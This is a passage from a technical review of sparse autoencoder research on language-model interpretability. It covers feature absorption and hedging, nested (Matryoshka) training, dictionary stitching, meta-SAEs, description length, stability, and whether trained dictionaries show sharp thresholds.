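The same parent and child show why. Suppose the SAE has only one latent for both. If the latent points exactly along the parent's direction, it misses the child, and the average squared error is 0.02. Adding 0.24 of the child's direction for each unit of the parent's makes the fit slightly worse when the parent is alone but improves it by more when both are present, so the average error falls to about 0.015, the lowest that one latent can reach. In a toy experiment with the same proportions, Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE that learned almost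 this mixture, with a child component about a quarter the size of the parent's. Raising the sparsity penalty didn't help, because including the child does not make the latent fire on more inputs.

Hedging can occur between correlated features even without a strict hierarchy. These features mix positively or negatively, as they do when L0 is too low. A high enough sparsity penalty can prevent the positive mixing but doesn't affect the negative mixing.

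To detect hedging in language models, the team added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it, along with a copy that had no added latents. If an old latent contained part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. They looked for this change in the decoder directions because absorption affects when a parent latent fires but not its decoder direction. In one trial, they added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192. The new latent fired on stylesheet links in web pages, and the old latent that lost the most of the new direction was for "rel", an attribute used in those links.

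The team repeated the 64-latent test at dictionary sizes from 128 to 65,536. Hedging fell steeply as the dictionary grew but never reached zero. Absorption, however, increases with dictionary size. In the two-feature example, an SAE with one latent blends the features and an SAE with two latents absorbs the parent feature, so neither size gives each feature a latent that fires whenever the feature is present.

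### A condition that every optimal dictionary must meet

Dorrell derives a more general result that covers both splitting and absorption. He analyses ideal dictionary learning, which minimises the same loss as a standard SAE but can set the activations on each input freely, without an encoder. At a minimum, no small change to the latents can lower the loss. Dorrell works out what must therefore be true if small changes that mix the activity of existing latents cannot lower it.

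Let $f_e(x)$ be the activation of latent $e$ on input $x$, and let $m_e$ be its average over all inputs, including those on which it is off. We can rescale the activation as

$$u_e(x) = \frac{f_e(x)}{m_e} - 1$$

which is −1 when the latent is off and 0 when it fires at its average level. Now choose another latent, $d$, and keep only the inputs on which $d$ is off. If $\theta_{de}$ is the angle between the two decoder directions, the condition for this pair is

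$$\min_{x:\,f_d(x)=0} u_e(x) \;\le\; -\cos\theta_{de} \;\le\; \max_{x:\,f_d(x)=0} u_e(x)$$

The full condition applies to all the latents jointly. The vector of values $-\cos\theta_{de}$, one for each latent $e$, must lie in the convex hull (the set of all weighted averages) of the vectors of $u_e(x)$ from the inputs on which $d$ is off.

Two unrelated, sparse latents easily satisfy the condition. When one is off, the other is sometimes off too and sometimes fires far above its average, so the allowed range covers every possible angle. A parent and child don't satisfy it, because the child is off whenever the parent is. The child's rescaled activation is then always −1, which reduces the condition to $\cos\theta_{de} = 1$. The two latents would need the same direction, which would make them useless as separate latents.

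In the two-feature example, the parent and child directions are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0 and coding them separately fails the condition. After absorption, one latent fires for the parent alone and the other fires when the parent and child occur together. The directions of these two latents have a cosine of 0.71, so the condition requires −0.71 to lie in the allowed range. That range is −1 to 49 while the first latent is off and −1 to 11.5 while the second is off, so the absorbed dictionary meets the condition. The condition does not include the sparsity penalty, so lowering the penalty does not make separate coding meet it.

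Splitting solves the problem in the same way as absorption, by making the categories mutually exclusive. An SAE with latents for "dog" and "labrador" could drop the dog latent and give each breed its own latent, or it could keep a broad dog latent that fires only on breeds without their own. Dorrell therefore regards absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others". By the same reasoning, the training objective favours ever finer categories as the dictionary grows very wide.

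Dorrell checked the condition on a standard SAE trained on GPT-2 small. About 3,700 latents fired often enough to test, and none of their 14 million pairs violated the condition. Sampled sets of up to 100 latents also passed. But violations appeared when Dorrell ran the same SAE on other layers or on very different text.

The pairwise check is easy to pass, however, because it depends on the range of a latent's activity, not how often it fires. If the decoder directions are perpendicular, a pair passes when the child latent fires above its average on just one input where the parent doesn't fire. A sparse latent's average is very low, so one stray activation may be enough. The result rules out strict hierarchies among the latents tested, but still allows a broad latent to fire almost every time a narrow one does. This is compatible with the many approximate parent and child pairs that Peng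 and colleagues found in an embedding model.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be optimal. The theory also assumes a penalty on activity and no encoder, so it may not describe TopK SAEs. And training may not reach the minimum, as seems to have happened in Plascencia's experiments. Within these limits, an optimal dictionary would split or absorb a hierarchy even if the model represented it perfectly, so we can't infer from a missing parent latent that the model lacks the parent feature.

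### Training several dictionary sizes at once

If the objective causes absorption, changing the objective should reduce it. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with an SAE named after Russian nesting dolls. Its latents have a fixed order, and the first few thousand must reconstruct the input without help from the rest. A larger group that includes them must do the same, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors at all these sizes:

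$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}} \lVert x-\hat{x}_m\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of sizes. The published version also has a small term to stop latents from dying.

We can make the parent latent a dictionary of its own inside the two-latent dictionary. If the parent stays off when the child is present, the inner dictionary reconstructs nothing on those inputs, and its average error is 0.04. If the parent fires, the error is 0.02. Absorption now makes the reconstruction worse, so the small saving in activity no longer justifies it.

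Bussmann and colleagues trained nested SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with five sizes, from 2,048 to 65,536 latents, and compared them with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs trained on the same data. With an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Nested |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Share of variance explained | 72% | 70% |

This is the best evidence that the objective matters. Both SAEs were trained on the same layer of the same language model and had the same full dictionary size, so the model's representation cannot explain why one absorbed ten times as much as the other.

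In a smaller experiment on a model trained on children's stories, a 300-latent dictionary had a latent that fired on female words and names. In an ordinary dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents. A nested dictionary of 25,000 latents also had latents for these names, but its broad latent still fired on them.

However, the nested objective pushes the SAE to learn broad latents whether or not the model uses broad features. This push was in the right direction in a toy model with a known hierarchy, where the SAE recovered the true parent and child features almost exactly, but nobody has comparable ground truth to check this in a large language model.

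### Whether nested training removes the problem

In the Gemma experiment, nested SAEs took about 50% longer to train than ordinary ones and explained slightly less of the variance. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) compared nested training with a way to get several sizes using less compute, which is to train one ordinary SAE and keep only its most active latents. Nested SAEs reconstructed better, but the cut-down SAE's latents were easier to interpret. Bussmann and colleagues had found nested and ordinary latents about equally interpretable.

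Some of the reported benefits are also less certain than the fall in absorption. Nested SAEs did especially well on two benchmarks that test whether removing a few latents removes one concept and leaves others intact. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that scores on both can get worse as an SAE trains, and advised against using them. Chanin did not evaluate the absorption measure.

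The more basic objection is that nested training brings back hedging, because its inner dictionaries are small SAEs, and small SAEs mix features. In the two-feature example, the inner latent has a lower error if it includes 0.24 of the child's direction. The loss term that prevents absorption therefore also moves the parent latent away from the parent's true direction.

Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it, so Chanin and colleagues balance the two in *Feature Hedging* by giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave an almost perfect SAE. On Gemma 2 2B, they gave each dictionary about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one, which improved several scores over equal weights and kept absorption low. They also show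 that one weight cannot always balance every feature, because the right value depends on how often the features occur together.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained several kinds of SAE with 4,096 latents on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, about two thirds of them arranged in hierarchies. The nested SAEs identified features best, with an F1 score that peaked at about 0.88, while supervised probes averaged 0.974. Every feature was a single direction by construction, so the errors came from the SAEs. Even if the atomic view is right about language models, a trained dictionary may therefore give a distorted list of the atoms. However, the dictionaries were deliberately smaller than the set of features, which makes hedging likely, so the experiment doesn't show how well a dictionary as large as the feature set would do.

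Despite these problems, Google DeepMind used nested training in *Gemma Scope 2* to correct flaws in the first Gemma Scope, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* gives lower absorption as a reason. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the most useful features in one nested training run may not reappear in another, or at a different level of sparsity. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) changes the objective in a different way. It traces both splitting and absorption to scoring sparsity one input at a time, and adds a term that encourages the SAE to choose latents consistently across inputs. It reports less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality.

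Nested training also requires the researcher to choose the dictionary sizes. Nested training protects a parent from absorption only if some inner dictionary contains the parent's latent without the child's. If both latents first appear at the same level, every dictionary has either both or neither, and absorbing the parent reduces activity without reducing accuracy, as it does in an ordinary SAE. In the Gemma experiment, more than half of the latents belonged to the outermost level. Bussmann and colleagues also tried choosing the sizes at random for each batch, which would separate more of these pairs, but the fixed sizes scored slightly better.

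## The view that no size is canonical and size should suit the purpose

Researchers using nested training still have to choose the dictionary sizes. Leask and colleagues argue that no size suits every purpose and that researchers should try several. In their experiments, small dictionaries missed information that larger ones captured, while latents in a large dictionary often broke down into simpler parts.

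### Moving latents between dictionaries

To test whether a dictionary is complete, Leask and colleagues move latents into it from a larger one, which they call stitching. Because an SAE's reconstruction is a sum, a latent from another SAE can join it without any change to the rest. The method has four steps:

1. For each latent in the larger dictionary, find the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one.
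2. Call the latent novel if that cosine similarity is below a threshold, and a reconstruction latent if it is above. The threshold was 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B.
3. Insert the novel latents into the smaller dictionary and measure the reconstruction error.
4. Link each reconstruction latent to every similar latent in the smaller dictionary, then swap each linked group as a whole.

The last step removes the old latents because keeping both versions would count the same information twice. In an earlier post on the method, Bussmann and Leask call the 0.7 threshold somewhat arbitrary, but it is near the point where inserting a latent stops helping and starts to hurt. They inserted each latent from a 1,536-latent dictionary, one at a time, into a dictionary of 768:

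| Type of latent | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (657) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction (879) | 281 | 598 |

One novel latent fired on the phrase "make sure". The closest latent in the smaller dictionary, with a cosine similarity of only 0.35, responded to words like "suggest" and "note". Inserting all 657 novel latents into the smaller dictionary lowered its error by almost 10%. The larger dictionary's error was about 18% lower than the smaller one's, so the novel latents supplied roughly half of the improvement. Swapping a group of reconstruction latents usually raised the error but almost always lowered L0, which suggests these latents mainly made the description sparser.

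Random differences between training runs are unlikely to explain most of the novel latents. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7, versus 57% between the dictionaries with 1,536 and 768 latents. They used stitching to move step by step through the five smallest of their eight GPT-2 dictionaries, from 768 latents to 12,288. Stitching also worked between Gemma dictionaries with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

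These results show that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete, but a larger one could still be complete. Peng and colleagues' theory would also predict this pattern, since it holds that a small dictionary has no room for the rarer atoms. The case against a canonical size therefore depends on whether the latents in large dictionaries are atomic.

### Latents composed of other latents

Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction. A small dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and shape, can describe a blue square using two of them. A larger dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one. The six latents already reconstruct every object perfectly, but the sparsity penalty favours the nine because, as in absorption, one combined latent needs less total activity than two separate ones.

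Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in a real dictionary by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, about four of which were active for each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

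The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, leaving nearly half of the differences between latents unexplained. GPT-4o-mini also read descriptions of the meta-latents active for one latent and had to pick that latent's description out of five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. But the four wrong answers described random latents, so knowing the general topic would often have been enough.

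The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. When the team replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest direction from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. This is good evidence that many latents in the large dictionary contain directions that a small dictionary represents separately. It doesn't show that the model has no atoms. Because "scientist" applies whenever Einstein comes up, an SAE can activate fewer latents by putting the "scientist" direction into the Einstein latent, as in absorption, which produces what Peng and colleagues would call a molecule.

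Composition also explains why latents from successive dictionaries need not form a tree. In a hierarchy, as Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026) define it in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, any two clusters are either nested or separate. "Blue" and "square" overlap, but neither contains the other. A researcher tracking the "blue" latent would see it split into blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles, and one tracking "square" would see it split into a different set that includes the same blue-square latent. In deterministic annealing, each new codevector splits off from one cluster, so it can't have two parents in this way. Leask and colleagues found latents in their larger dictionaries that closely matched more than one latent in a smaller one, as expected under composition.

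The 0.7 threshold can detect only simple combinations. An equal blend of two perpendicular directions just passes it, as in the pets example, but an equal blend of three has a cosine of only 0.58 with each, so stitching would label it novel. Inserting such a blend should usually raise the error, because the smaller dictionary already represents its parts. Only 29 of the 657 novel latents raised the error, which suggests that such blends were uncommon in the 1,536-latent dictionary.

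### Choosing the shortest description

If no size is right for every purpose, researchers need a way to choose. Reconstruction error can't decide, because it generally falls as the dictionary grows. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the SAE that gives the shortest description of the activations at a fixed level of accuracy. For one input, they put the length at no more than about

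$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 M)\ \text{bits}$$

where $B$ is the number of bits needed for each active latent's strength and $\log_2 M$ is the number needed to identify it. A small dictionary uses many latents per input, while a very large one needs more bits to name each latent. The shortest description may therefore lie in between.

With $B = 7$, a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 needs 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 numbers of the activation vector directly takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens would need about 2,006 bits by the same formula. (The published figure is 13,993 because it multiplies the two terms instead of adding them.) The comparison slightly favours the SAE because it captures only 93% of the variance, while the other two methods lose nothing.

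Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, using SAEs with the same reconstruction error. Latents in the narrowest dictionaries represented small fragments, and those in the widest looked like whole digits. A dictionary of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its latents represented pen strokes that several digits share.

Description length can also penalize unnecessary combined latents. Suppose two features each occur on 10% of inputs. If each latent's on or off state is coded separately, two separate latents take 0.938 bits per input. Adding a latent for the pair always lowers L0, but if the features are independent, it raises the total to 0.954 bits. If the pair occurs on 5% of inputs, the features occur together often enough that adding the latent lowers the total to 0.859 bits.

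The same calculation doesn't favour the basic latents for coloured shapes. If all nine objects are equally common, the six basic latents take 5.51 bits per object and the nine combined ones take 4.53. A code that used the fact that each object has exactly one colour and one shape would need 3.17 bits with either dictionary. The decoder would still take fewer bits to describe with six directions than with nine, but it only has to be described once, so this difference becomes negligible with enough data. Description length is therefore not a reliable way to find atoms.

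The researcher must also decide how much error to allow. With $B = 7$, the formula gives 584 bits for the smallest of the eight GPT-2 dictionaries and 1,035 for the largest, but the largest has less than half the error. Which is better depends on how much the researcher values the extra accuracy. Temperature sets the same tradeoff between error and information in deterministic annealing.

### Performance on a task

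Leask and colleagues tried to predict known properties of a text, such as its language or whether a review was positive, from a single latent. Across eight datasets, no dictionary size was consistently best. On a test of removing one concept while leaving others intact, scores tended to fall as the dictionary grew, though not at every step. Chanin later warned about benchmarks of this kind, which is a reason to trust the second result less.

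Even on one task, the best size can depend on the measure. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) compares four dictionaries for a model that predicts deaths from hospital records. The dictionary with 640 latents best accounted for the model's predictions, while the one with 1,280 best matched the clinically important data. A researcher checking the model and a doctor reading its explanations could reasonably choose different dictionaries.

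Other researchers weigh several measures informally. *Med-SegLens* (2026), a study of models that outline structures in medical images, compares dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as wide as the activation vector and chooses 16, because the smallest had broad, mixed latents and the largest had many dead ones. *ELROND* (2026), which studies image generators, uses the smallest of six dictionaries because most of the extra capacity in the larger ones went unused. The share of live latents fell from 73% in the smallest dictionary, which had 2,048 latents, to 14% in the largest, which had 65,536. But the number of live latents rose by at least 41% with every doubling, from 1,497 to 9,228, so the smallest dictionary was the most efficient but not the most complete.

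### Stability and atomicity

A canonical dictionary should also be unique, so training twice should produce the same latents. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls this a "bare minimum" requirement. A researcher could train several SAEs at each size and choose the size at which the most latents recur, but recurrence also depends on other settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three TopK SAEs at each value of $k$ on a small language model, all with 8,192 latents. They called a latent stable if it had a match in both of the other SAEs. About 64% of latents were stable when $k$ was 64, 56% at 128, and 3% at 256.

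At the highest $k$, most latents hardly ever fired, but even among the active ones only about 16% were stable. Stability also increased with training. At a $k$ of 64, 15% of the latents the team could classify were stable after 50 million tokens, compared with 76% after a billion. A dictionary might therefore look unstable only because its training ended too soon.

Lim and colleagues found that latents with many close neighbours recurred more often than isolated latents, which they had expected to be the most stable. Since splitting produces groups of latents with similar directions, choosing the most stable dictionary won't necessarily avoid splitting. High stability can also be an artefact of the method. Archetypal SAEs build each decoder direction as a weighted average of points from the data. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes the reported stability of these SAEs to the design of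 the stability measure and to runs that started from the same dictionary.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes an ideal set of "atomic interpretable units" with five properties: each latent represents one concept, no two represent the same concept, every concept has a latent, no latent is dead, and only a few are active on each input. If a dictionary has fewer latents than this set, some concepts are missing or share a latent. If it has more, some latents are dead or redundant.

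They evaluated more than 600 SAEs. In one test, they gave a language model an explanation of a latent and asked it to rank three passages by how strongly the latent fired on them. For the quarter of latents that contributed most to total activity, the model ranked all three correctly 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small, but the most active latents also had more near-duplicates. In one dictionary, two latents had similar decoder directions, but one fired on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". They call this feature sharding, and it means that a dictionary with more latents may not represent more concepts.

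This framework can identify faults in a dictionary but doesn't determine the ideal number of latents. Zhang and Wang define a good match relative to a set of concepts at a stated level of detail, and someone has to choose that level. "Dog" could be one unit in a study of how a model recognises animals but too broad in a study of breeds.

### The same problem in clustering

Researchers who cluster data have long had to choose the number of clusters, and there is a proof that no method can meet every reasonable demand. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considers methods that receive only the distances between points and divide the points into groups. The theorem says that no such method can meet all three of these conditions:

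- **Scale invariance.** Multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the clusters unchanged.
- **Richness.** Every possible grouping of the points is the result for some set of distances.
- **Consistency.** Moving points closer together within clusters and farther apart between clusters leaves the clusters unchanged.

Consistency is the most disputed condition. Suppose a method puts points at 0, 1, 2 and 3 in one cluster. Moving them to 0, 0.01, 1 and 1.01 shortens every distance, so a consistent method must still return one cluster, even though the points now form two tight pairs. Scale invariance then requires one cluster for points at 0, 1, 100 and 101 as well.

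Fixing the number of clusters in advance, as in k-means, gives up Kleinberg's richness condition. Fixing the dictionary size is a similar choice. But Kleinberg's theorem doesn't prove that a canonical dictionary is impossible, because it applies only to clusters that don't overlap, and latents can overlap.

Kuroda and colleagues show that the conflict disappears if the method returns a hierarchy instead of one grouping. In the example, the hierarchy can keep the large cluster and add the two pairs inside it. Infinitely many methods meet versions of all three conditions, and none always gives a hierarchy that contains all the others. Any finite collection of these methods agrees on clusters that are far enough apart. This is an argument for keeping several levels of detail, as nested SAEs do, although a strict hierarchy still could not include both "blue" and "square".

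The amount of data sets another limit. In *How many clusters?*, Still and Bialek point out that with perfect knowledge of the data's distribution, there is no best temperature and so no best number of clusters. More clusters always give a more detailed description, at a higher cost in information. With a finite sample, however, some of that detail is noise. Their method groups items by the measurements made on each, and asks how much a cluster's label reveals about those measurements. With $N$ measurements sorted into $K$ bins, noise inflates the answer by about

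$$\frac{K}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits per cluster}$$

Subtracting this amount for every cluster gives a corrected score that stops rising once another cluster adds less information than the amount subtracted. In one test, the items came from five distributions. With 5,000 measurements in 100 bins, the amount subtracted was about 0.014 bits per cluster, and the method found only four clusters. With at least twice as many measurements, it found all five.

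The method finds the largest number of clusters that the data can support, which is the true number only if one exists. When Still and Bialek applied it to points spread around a ring, which has no natural divisions, the supported number grew with the sample until it levelled off at about 25, a limit set by the 50 bins they used. Plateaus in deterministic annealing can suggest natural scales when there are gaps between clusters, but a ring has no such gaps.

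The formula applies to clusters, not to sums of latents, so it can't give a maximum dictionary size. The same concern still applies to rare concepts. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activation vectors, so a feature present on one in a billion would appear only about eight times, which is little evidence for how to split it further.

### Whether the search for canonical units should continue

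The main objection to choosing size by purpose is that one kind of SAE failing to find canonical units is not enough reason to give up on them. The GPT-2 dictionaries had a much lower L0 than the value of about 200 that worked best for Chanin and Garriga-Alonso on other small models. If the dictionaries were too sparse, their composed latents reflect the low L0 more than they reflect the model. Leask and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

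A different training objective can make latents harder to decompose without changing the dictionary size. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained a meta-SAE alongside an ordinary one and penalised any latent whose direction the meta-SAE could easily rebuild. On GPT-2 large, this reduced the average tendency of latents to fire together by 7.5%. Separate latents for "too hot" and "me too" replaced a single latent for the word "too". The average interpretability score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, but reconstruction error was 9% higher and only 51.6% of the latents improved. A stronger penalty made latents fire together more often. The method makes latents somewhat more atomic, but is far from producing a canonical set.

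Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist. They recommend either looking for such units with other methods or choosing a dictionary size that works for the task, and a researcher can do both. Even if Peng and colleagues are right about atoms, a model may have far more atoms than any trainable dictionary can hold, so researchers would still have to decide how many to recover.

A dictionary can also combine latents from dictionaries of different sizes. Bussmann and Leask combined novel latents from several GPT-2 dictionaries and retrained the decoder. The result had 40,214 latents and a lower error than the ordinary dictionary with 98,304. Its L0 was also much higher, which they thought made the comparison difficult. If the original dictionaries were too sparse, a higher L0 could be an advantage. Repeating the stitching and meta-SAE experiments on dictionaries trained with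 an L0 of about 200 would help show how much of the composition comes from sparsity.

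## Whether trained dictionaries show sharp thresholds

The four views differ on how abruptly a dictionary should change as it grows. If growth works like annealing, a broad latent should survive over a range of sizes and then split at a point that researchers can calculate in advance. If larger dictionaries recover a fixed stock of atoms, new latents should arrive steadily, in rough order of prevalence. If the training objective produces the splits, any thresholds would depend on the loss as well as the data. The view that size should suit the purpose implies nothing about how abrupt the changes should be. The best-tested threshold for an SAE-like loss concerns the sparsity penalty, not dictionary size, and the evidence that trained dictionaries follow it is mixed.

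### When one parent latent costs less than several child latents

*HiPACE* derives this threshold for a family of related concepts, such as fruit with the children apple, banana and pear. All the children share a parent direction $v$ of length one. Each child also has a direction of its own, $r_i$, at right angles to $v$ and to the other children's. Child $i$ is stored as $v + \alpha r_i$, so $\alpha$ sets how much the children differ. Several children can be active at once, and with $k$ of them active the activation vector is

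$$x = k\,v + \alpha\sum_{i\ \text{active}} r_i$$

The loss is the squared error plus $\lambda$ for every latent that fires, however strongly it fires. Using one latent per active child reconstructs $x$ exactly and costs $\lambda k$. Using a single parent latent, firing at strength $k$, costs only $\lambda$ in sparsity but misses all the child-specific parts. Each missing part adds $\alpha^2$ to the error, for a total cost of $\alpha^2 k + \lambda$. The parent latent is at least as cheap when $\alpha^2 k + \lambda \le \lambda k$, which rearranges to

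$$\lambda \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha^2 = 0.25$ and three active children, the threshold is $0.75/2 = 0.375$. At that penalty both codings cost 1.125.

| Penalty λ | Three child latents | Two child latents | One parent latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.05 |
| 0.375 | 1.125 | 1.11 | 1.125 |
| 0.45 | 1.35 | 1.26 | 1.20 |

The middle column shows an option that the theorem leaves out, in which two child latents firing at 1.44 instead of 1 replace all three, with an error of 0.361. This option has the lowest loss of the three when the penalty is between 0.361 and 0.389, so even in this idealised case the change from children to parent can pass through an intermediate stage.

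The threshold resembles a critical temperature in that the frequency of the family doesn't affect it. But dictionary size doesn't affect it either. In the comparison, each coding has as many latents as it needs, so the comparison can't predict what happens when a researcher adds latents without changing $\lambda$.

The threshold also varies from input to input. When $\alpha^2$ is 0.25, an input with two active children switches to the parent latent at a penalty of 0.5, and one with ten switches at 0.278. With only one active child, the child latent always gives a lower loss. A single dictionary used for all these inputs would therefore have a range of thresholds.

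The usual SAE penalty is on total activity, which changes the calculation further. In the example, the parent latent fires at strength 3, while three child latents with unit-length directions fire at about 1.12 each, or 3.35 in total. Using the parent reduces the number of active latents by two but total activity by only about a tenth, so the formula doesn't apply to a standard SAE.

*HiPACE* calls this collapse into the parent "absorption", which is nearly the reverse of the term's usual meaning. It states in an appendix that the threshold does not predict the failures Chanin and colleagues measured.

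### Tests of the threshold

The first test used artificial families that fit the assumptions exactly. *HiPACE* tried 30 combinations of family size and $\alpha^2$, with 20,000 samples for each. For every combination, it found the penalty at which using the parent latent gave a lower loss on half of the samples with at least two active children. The largest difference from the predicted penalty was about 5%. The test compared the losses of the two codings without training any dictionaries. It therefore confirms that one formula can summarise inputs with different numbers of active children, but it can't show that training finds the coding with the lower loss.

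They trained TopK SAEs on 16 combinations. A TopK SAE has no $\lambda$, so they varied the number of latents allowed to fire and looked for the change. In 12 cases it came within one step of the predicted number. The other four all had families of 16 children, and there the dictionaries kept a parent latent alongside child-specific ones. Such mixtures never beat both pure codings when each active latent adds a fixed penalty, but they may do better under a fixed limit on active latents.

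To test a real model, the team used public TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160m, a small open language model. They took families of nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and estimated each family's threshold. They then measured how much better the SAEs' decoder directions matched the family's parent direction than its children's. The theory predicts that this difference should be larger when the threshold is lower, giving a negative correlation. On families set aside for this test, the correlation was −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11, after controlling for family size. None of 500 random regroupings of the children gave a correlation as strong.

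These correlations are good evidence that the measure picks up real families but weak evidence for a threshold. For a fixed family size, the estimated threshold depends only on $\alpha^2$, so the correlations show that families whose children differ little have more parent-like decoder directions. A gradual change would also produce this pattern. The team also did not vary the penalty to see whether any family switched.

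The measure also replaced one that the team had preregistered, the share of a family's words that had the same most active latent. They had committed to counting a correlation of −0.6 or lower as a success, but the result was +0.41. They attributed much of this to family size, because a single latent can more easily be the most active one for most words in a small family. After they corrected for family size, the correlation was close to zero. They developed the new measure on one set of families and froze it before scoring the others. This protects the later result against tuning on the test data, but the first attempt still failed. The original measure also changed with dictionary size, although the formula doesn't include dictionary size, and the team acknowledges that this points to a real failure of the theory to transfer.

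A further experiment added directions to the model's activations at layer 6. Adding a family's parent direction made the model favour the parent word, but adding a child direction had the same median effect. The directions therefore affect the model's output, but the experiment doesn't distinguish parent latents from child latents.

### A phase diagram without the expected phases

Plascencia trained SAEs at 165 settings to look for boundaries between where an SAE recovers the true features, where it merges a parent with its child, and where it splits one feature between several latents. The mathematician Lionel Levine had proposed the experiment as an open problem, with the data, the training method and the definitions of success fixed in advance. The settings combined five sparsity penalties, three dictionary sizes and eleven values for the share of feature pairs that were parent and child.

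Plascencia's 200 fits covered ten of these settings, and none recovered all 256 features or merged a parent with its child. Full recovery required every feature to have its own latent with a cosine of at least 0.95, but only 0.42% of features did. Plascencia calls this outcome a diffuse phase. Each input activates a large share of the dictionary, and the latents together reproduce the input vector almost perfectly without lining up with its features.

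Raising the penalty did not produce a sudden change. With half of the pairs nested, the cosine between a typical feature and its closest latent rose from 0.47 at the lowest penalty to 0.73 at the second highest, then fell to 0.58 at the highest. The experiment could have missed a sharp step because it tested only five widely spaced penalties, but none of them produced recovery or merging. Changing the share of nested pairs made little difference. However, nesting also made the child features much rarer, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

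Doubling the dictionary did the most to increase the number of matched features:

| With half of the pairs nested and λ = 0.001 | 256 latents | 512 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Typical cosine with the closest latent | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Features matched at 0.95 or above | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| Runs with a split | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a close match by chance, but adding 256 random directions would raise the typical cosine by only 0.02 or 0.03, so most of the improvement is real. The splits were duplicates and appeared in only a quarter of the runs at the same setting. If a sharp threshold exists near this size, its location must vary between runs.

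Plascencia doubled the number of updates at the best 256-latent setting, but the typical cosine only rose from 0.727 to 0.729. The 3,300 further fits, trained the usual way on small random batches, covered the whole grid and did no better. No setting matched more than 4.6% of the features on average. A third of the fits had only 128 latents, too few to recover all 256 features, but the rest had enough.

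### What the diffuse phase means for theories of the optimum

Much of the theory behind the four views describes the best possible dictionary. The *HiPACE* threshold comes from comparing ideal codings, and Dorrell's conditions hold at a minimum of the loss. Critical temperatures also describe minima, but gradual cooling helps annealing stay near them. An SAE starts with all its latents pointing in random directions, so it has no comparable process to keep it near a minimum. Plascencia's runs settled on solutions that the theory had not described.

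Plascencia's SAEs may have reached the optimum, however. The proof that the best dictionary merges a parent with its child covers only two features and assumes optimal activations. The SAEs had to represent 256 features, and their encoder had to compute every activation in one step from a weighted sum. The best dictionary under those constraints might itself be diffuse. This could be tested by keeping the same data and optimising the activations directly, without an encoder. If the true features then emerged, the encoder would be the likely cause of the diffuse dictionaries.

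The design of the SAE limits the result too. As the open problem required, Plascencia used a plain ReLU SAE with a sparsity penalty. It had no method for reviving dead latents, and shrinkage from the penalty may explain the decline at the highest setting. All the runs used the same 256 feature directions. The simulated TopK dictionaries that Peng and colleagues trained did much better, although they had more dimensions. The TopK dictionaries in *HiPACE* also came close to the theory on families of fewer than 16 children. A theorem about the optimum can therefore be a fair guide to a trained dictionary in small or favourable cases, but Plascencia's experiment shows that low reconstruction error is not enough to identify these cases.

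### Disagreement between training runs

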